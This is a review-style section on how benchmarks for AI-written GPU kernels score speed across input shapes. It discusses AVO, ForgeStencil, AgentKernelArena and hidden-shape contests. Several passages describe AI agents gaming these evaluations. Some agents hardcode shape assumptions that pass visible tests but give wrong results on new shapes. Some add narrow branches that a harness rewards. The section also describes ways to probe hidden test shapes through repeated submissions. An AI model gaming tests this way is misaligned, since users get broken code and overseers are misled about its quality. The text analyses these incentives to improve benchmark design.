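The agent in *AVO* tuned its kernel on four sequence lengths from 4096 to 32,768, each with and without a causal mask, which stops a token from using later tokens. The batch size fell as the length rose, which kept the total at 32,768 tokens. For the wider test, Chen and colleagues ran all 80 combinations of five batch sizes, eight lengths from 1024 to 131,072 and the two mask settings, including the eight tuned configurations.

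They compared the kernel with cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural network routines, and with FlashAttention-4, an open-source kernel that experts had spent months optimizing. They also tested a version that the agent had adapted in about 30 minutes for grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share keys and values.

| | Mean gain over cuDNN | Faster than cuDNN | Mean gain over FlashAttention-4 | Faster than FlashAttention-4 |
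|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head attention | 9.97% | 68 of 80 | 3.03% | 74 of 80 |
| Grouped-query attention | 7.07% | 75 of 80 | 2.45% | 68 of 80 |

The gains are geometric means, so they give little information about the configurations where the kernel was no faster. For multi-head attention, there were 12 such configurations compared with cuDNN. If the kernel tied with cuDNN on all 12, it was 11.8% faster on average on the other 68. If it ran at 0.9 times cuDNN's speed on the 12, it was 13.9% faster on average on the other 68. Both cases give a mean gain of 9.97% over all 80 configurations, but in the second, a user with one of those 12 shapes would get a kernel slower than cuDNN's.

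In the earlier test, the kernel beat cuDNN on all four tuned configurations with a causal mask. If it won on those four again, at least eight of the 12 configurations where it did not win were new shapes.

Even so, the mean gain over cuDNN on the full grid was higher than the best gain on any tuned configuration (3.5%). Much of this is because cuDNN is slow on some shapes. At the two longest sequence lengths with batch size 8, the agent's kernel was 23.92% faster than cuDNN but only 1.89% faster than FlashAttention-4, so FlashAttention-4 must have been about 22% faster than cuDNN there. Speedup can change between tuned and new shapes because of the baseline as well as the candidate, so a second baseline or a roofline time helps separate the two effects.

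The choice of test shapes also determines how much each kind of shape counts toward the score. The 16 configurations with the two longest sequence lengths and batch sizes of at least 2 make up a fifth of the grid but contribute 38% of the summed log speedup over cuDNN. They would dominate a score based on total time, because the arithmetic in attention grows with the batch size times the square of the sequence length, and these 16 account for 91% of it if each configuration runs once. If runtime is proportional to arithmetic, the total-time speedup over cuDNN is about 1.2x, a gain roughly twice that of the geometric mean.

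Two of the optimizations don't depend on a particular sequence length or batch size, which helps explain why the kernel did well on most new shapes. The first, which produced the largest single improvement, removed a conditional check from the kernel's inner loop. The kernel now always multiplies a running total by a correction factor, which is 1 when the total needs no correction. This change raised mean throughput by 8.1% without a causal mask and by 1.6% with one. The second gave more registers (the GPU's fastest storage) to a group of threads that had run short of them.

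### A rule that encouraged branches for particular shapes

*ForgeStencil* aimed for as much specialization as possible. Its agent writes a kernel for each combination of stencil, grid shape and number format. One operator can contain several kernels, with code that picks between them. For example, one simple seven-point stencil uses one kernel for cubes and another for elongated slabs. The library contains 81 kernels, and the 41 benchmarked configurations use 15 of them.

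The test harness accepts an edit only if the results stay correct and no previously accepted case becomes more than 2% slower, measured over seven timing passes on an idle GPU. An edit that speeds up one shape by changing code shared with others may fail this test. A new branch that runs only for that shape is much safer, so the rule gives the agent a reason to add such branches. Chen and colleagues report that the kernels did split this way in later rounds and that the harness rewarded each split. They describe this behavior but don't claim to have established its cause.

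The mean speedup was 4.11 on cubic grids and 4.04 on long slabs and thin rectangular grids, a loss of only 1.7%. The effect was again uneven across operators. The speedup for one of them, a 27-point stencil, fell 21%, from 3.42 on cubes to 2.70 on thin slabs, though it still beat the baseline.

The slabs weren't entirely new, however. According to the comparison, tuning did not target them, but the same paper describes kernels written for slabs and an experiment that the agent abandoned because it was 1.4% slower on one slab. The 4.04 may partly reflect branches made for such shapes, so it is good evidence that the library handles slabs well but weaker evidence of how it handles shapes the agent never considered.

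The same project also sped up 100 complete applications, five of which came with more than one data set. For convolution3D, the speedup was 2.08 on a single data set but 1.36 on average over all of them. For minisweep, it was 3.16 on one and 5.78 on average. Data sets can differ in more than shape, but these cases show that testing on one input can overstate or understate the average speedup.

### Correct on every visible shape, wrong on new ones

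*AgentKernelArena* has the clearest evidence of kernels that fail on new shapes. In two of its three task categories, agents speed up existing code in HIP (AMD's counterpart to CUDA) or Triton (a Python-based language for kernels). In the third, they write a HIP kernel to replace PyTorch code. The agents see several shapes while they work, and the benchmark later also runs each kernel on shapes they never saw, such as sizes that are not powers of two.

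Optimizations of existing kernels mostly carried over to the new shapes, but many of the kernels written from scratch for the PyTorch tasks gave wrong results. Younesian and colleagues conclude that agents writing from scratch frequently hardcode assumptions about shape. These failures were hard to predict from the visible tests, where six of the eight agent configurations were correct on at least 97% of the PyTorch tasks. An existing kernel usually has code for awkward sizes already, and an agent that only makes it faster can leave that code in place. This probably explains much of the difference, although the PyTorch tasks also require more new code.

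Even several visible shapes can share a property that inputs in actual use may lack. In a July 2026 blog post, Younesian and colleagues describe a Triton task for RMS normalization, an operation that rescales each row of a matrix. The five test shapes have rows of 128, 512, 1024, 2048 and 4096 numbers. All are powers of two, so a kernel that works only for powers of two would pass every test. Replacing one of these lengths with 1000 would expose such a kernel.

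The benchmark summarizes the change on new shapes as a generalization gap:

gap = (mean speedup on visible shapes − mean speedup on new shapes) / mean speedup on visible shapes

The gap in mean speedup between visible and new shapes is hard to interpret by itself. A kernel that runs at 0.9 times the baseline's speed on every shape has a gap of 0, and so does a kernel with a speedup of 3 on every shape. The gap also depends on how wrong results are scored. Suppose a kernel has a speedup of 3 on every visible shape and on three of five new shapes, but gives wrong results on the other two. The gap is 40% if wrong results count as a speedup of 0, and 0 if they are left out of the mean.

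The main score also excludes this gap. It adds 20 points for compiling, 100 points for correct results on all visible shapes, and 100 times the arithmetic mean speedup across shapes. In the earlier ten-shape example, the narrow kernel would earn 312 points and the broad one 270. The agents in the experiment weren't trained on this score, but training on it would create an incentive to produce narrow kernels.

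The blog post instead defines the speedup in the result file as the baseline's time divided by the optimized kernel's time, and notes that the baseline time is an average over shapes. If the optimized time is averaged in the same way, the result is the speedup in total time for running each shape once. The narrow kernel would then score only 208 points, fewer than the broad kernel. Anyone planning to train a model on this benchmark should check which calculation the code uses.

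### Using the same settings for every shape

Too little specialization also makes kernels slower. Redko and colleagues found that language models reuse nearly the same launch parameters, such as tile sizes and thread counts, whatever the input size. The resulting runtimes were up to 1.76 times the best runtime.

That experiment covered two models and three operations, and the share of correct kernels barely changed across the ten sizes. A test that checked only correctness on new shapes would therefore give these models a good result without detecting the lost speed.

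Comparing tuned and new shapes can also miss this loss, because a kernel that never adapted to any shape has no special advantage on the tuned ones. The loss appears only when the kernel is compared with a reference that is fast at every size. In the matrix multiplication example from the start, a fixed tile size of 32 reached about 97% of the best speed on the small input and 60% on the large one. The arithmetic mean of these is 0.78 and the harmonic mean is 0.74, so either would reveal the problem, while a benchmark with only the small input would miss it.

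Redko and colleagues also had models tune only the parameter values of fixed code. The models tried a narrower range of values than a standard search program and ended up with slower kernels. In a separate test, models wrote kernels for TVM, a neural network compiler, and competed with its automatic tuner. The two were roughly level on KernelBench's original sizes, but at much smaller sizes the tuner did better on 65 to 71% of the kernels, depending on the model.

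The models in the ten-size experiment wrote each kernel without seeing timings, while the agents in *AVO* and *ForgeStencil* made hundreds of measured attempts. This may be why those models specialized so little and *ForgeStencil*'s agent specialized so much. If so, specialization is more likely to come from optimizing against a score than from how a model writes kernels by default. The studies also used different models and operations, so they can't show which explanation is right.

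### Is it fair to test other shapes?

*KernelBench-Verified* argues that testing a kernel on other shapes measures its robustness rather than the quality of its optimization, because programmers make kernels fast by using what they know about the shape.

There is good evidence that specialization can make kernels faster. Lange and colleagues found that telling the models the input shape could produce faster kernels. *ForgeStencil*'s specialized kernels beat the strongest public alternative in all 37 cases where one existed, although some of that advantage may come from the agent's long search rather than specialization.

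Whether a kernel should be judged on other shapes depends on which shapes the task is meant to cover. *KernelArc* includes an experiment in which a single agent works for up to eight hours on one 4096 by 4096 matrix multiplication, guided by instructions from human experts. The paper calls this a deliberately favorable case and acknowledges that the result is specific to the shape, so timing the kernel on another size would not test anything the paper claims. Similarly, kernels for a deployed model with fixed dimensions don't need to be tested on other shapes as long as those dimensions stay fixed.

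The RMS normalization task, by contrast, asks the agent to speed up a function from vLLM, a program for running language models, without changing how other code calls it. That code can pass rows of any length the original function accepts. The five listed shapes are only a sample of the function's use, so a kernel that fails on rows of 1000 numbers has broken the function. On such a task, the user also wants speed on unlisted shapes, which makes *KernelBench-Verified*'s distinction between robustness and optimization hard to maintain.

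Some tasks fall between these cases because they list their shapes without saying whether the list is complete. A designer can remove the ambiguity by stating the range in the task, for example "M from 1 to 16,384, with N and K fixed". The entrant can then specialize the kernel for those values of N and K, and a test with a new value of M in that range is fair.

Even when a task specifies only one shape, a test on other shapes has a limited use, which is to check whether the kernel rejects an unsupported shape or silently returns wrong numbers. Any kernel that rejects the shape should pass this check, with no deduction for speed.

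### Hidden shapes as part of the score

A benchmark can put new shapes into the score itself by keeping them secret. In *CANN Bench*, Gao and colleagues use 80 hidden cases for each operator in addition to the 20 public ones. According to *ForgeKernel*, the first season combined the two results with a weighted geometric mean:

final score = (public score)^0.2 × (hidden score)^0.8

The 20 public cases share a weight of 0.2 and the 80 hidden ones share 0.8, so each case has a weight of 1%. If the public and hidden scores are similar, each case has about as much influence as it would if all 100 were public and equally weighted, so the change in incentive comes from hiding the 80 cases.

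Suppose an entrant can raise the score on any known case by 10% with a branch that runs only for that exact shape. If all 100 cases were public, the entrant could write 100 such branches and raise the final score by 10%. If 80 cases were hidden, the entrant could write only 20, which would raise the final score by 1.9%. If those branches made the general code worse, a 2.4% drop in the hidden score would cancel that gain.

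Specialization can still improve a kernel's score when the test shapes are hidden. For example, a branch for all matrices with few rows and many columns helps if some hidden shapes are of that kind. The benefit of a branch depends on how much of the hidden set it covers, so hiding the shapes favors conditions that describe a whole class of inputs over conditions that match a single size. Public weights can't create this preference, because they only determine which known shapes are worth a special branch.

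Hidden shapes also catch errors that the entrant didn't think to test for. If a kernel is wrong on 5% of the shapes in a task's range and the 80 hidden shapes are a random sample from that range, the chance that at least one exposes the error is more than 98%. If the kernel is wrong on only 1% of the range, the chance is 55%. But if the designer chose only multiples of 128 for the hidden set, a kernel that works only for multiples of 128 will pass every case, however many there are.

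### How submissions use up the secrecy

Entrants learn something about the hidden shapes from each score they receive. The simplest way to exploit this is to submit many versions and keep the best. Suppose 100 versions are equally good, but their hidden scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point. The highest score will be about 2.5 points above the average. With ten versions, the expected advantage is about 1.5 points.

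An entrant can also probe for particular hidden shapes. A kernel that deliberately runs slowly whenever M exceeds some limit loses points in proportion to the number of hidden shapes above that limit. If there were only one hidden shape, and its M were a multiple of 8 up to 65,536, 13 such submissions could find M by halving the range each time. The same method works for 80 hidden shapes but takes more submissions. The organizers can slow it down by limiting submissions, rounding returned scores, or using a second hidden set for the final ranking.

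Training can tune kernels to hidden shapes without any deliberate probing. If the same hidden shapes determine the reward over thousands of updates, the training algorithm reinforces whatever code does well on them, just as it would with public shapes, even if no prompt lists them.

Drawing new shapes for each group of kernels avoids rewarding specialization to a fixed set. A branch for one exact size then rarely improves the score, since that size seldom comes up again. All kernels in a group should run on the same shapes, because otherwise one could outrank another just by being tested on easier ones. The final evaluation still needs shapes that weren't used to train the model or choose between its versions.

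### Nobody seems to have compared the rules directly

No published experiment appears to have trained or run the same model under two rules for combining scores across shapes and compared how specialized its kernels were. The effects described in the earlier sections follow from the formulas. It is untested whether training on a rule that favors narrow kernels leads a model to write them.

The closest experiments, in *DRTriton* and *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, changed the reward curve or the training objective instead of the rule for combining scores across shapes.

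Comparing the four studies in this section doesn't fill the gap either. Lange and colleagues timed one shape and saw performance fall on new shapes for two of three operations, while the agent in *AVO* worked with eight configurations and its kernel did well on most others. These results would be expected if tuning on more shapes protects against specialization, but the studies also differ in their models, operations, baselines and amount of search, any of which could explain the difference.

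Existing tools would allow a direct test of the predicted incentive. Younesian and colleagues designed *AgentKernelArena* so that a user can replace the scoring function without changing how the benchmark measures kernels. AMD's *AgentKernelArena release notes* also list support for comparing labeled runs, testing on held-out shapes and passing scores to outside training systems. A researcher could train two copies of a model on the same tasks and shapes, scoring one by the arithmetic mean of speedups and the other by total-time speedup. If the incentive matters in practice, kernels from the copy trained on the arithmetic mean should have speedups that vary more from shape to shape.

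The two copies might also turn out the same if the model rarely writes narrow kernels or if the baseline leaves little room for large speedups. So the test would need a baseline that is slow on some shapes and a model that already varies its code between attempts.
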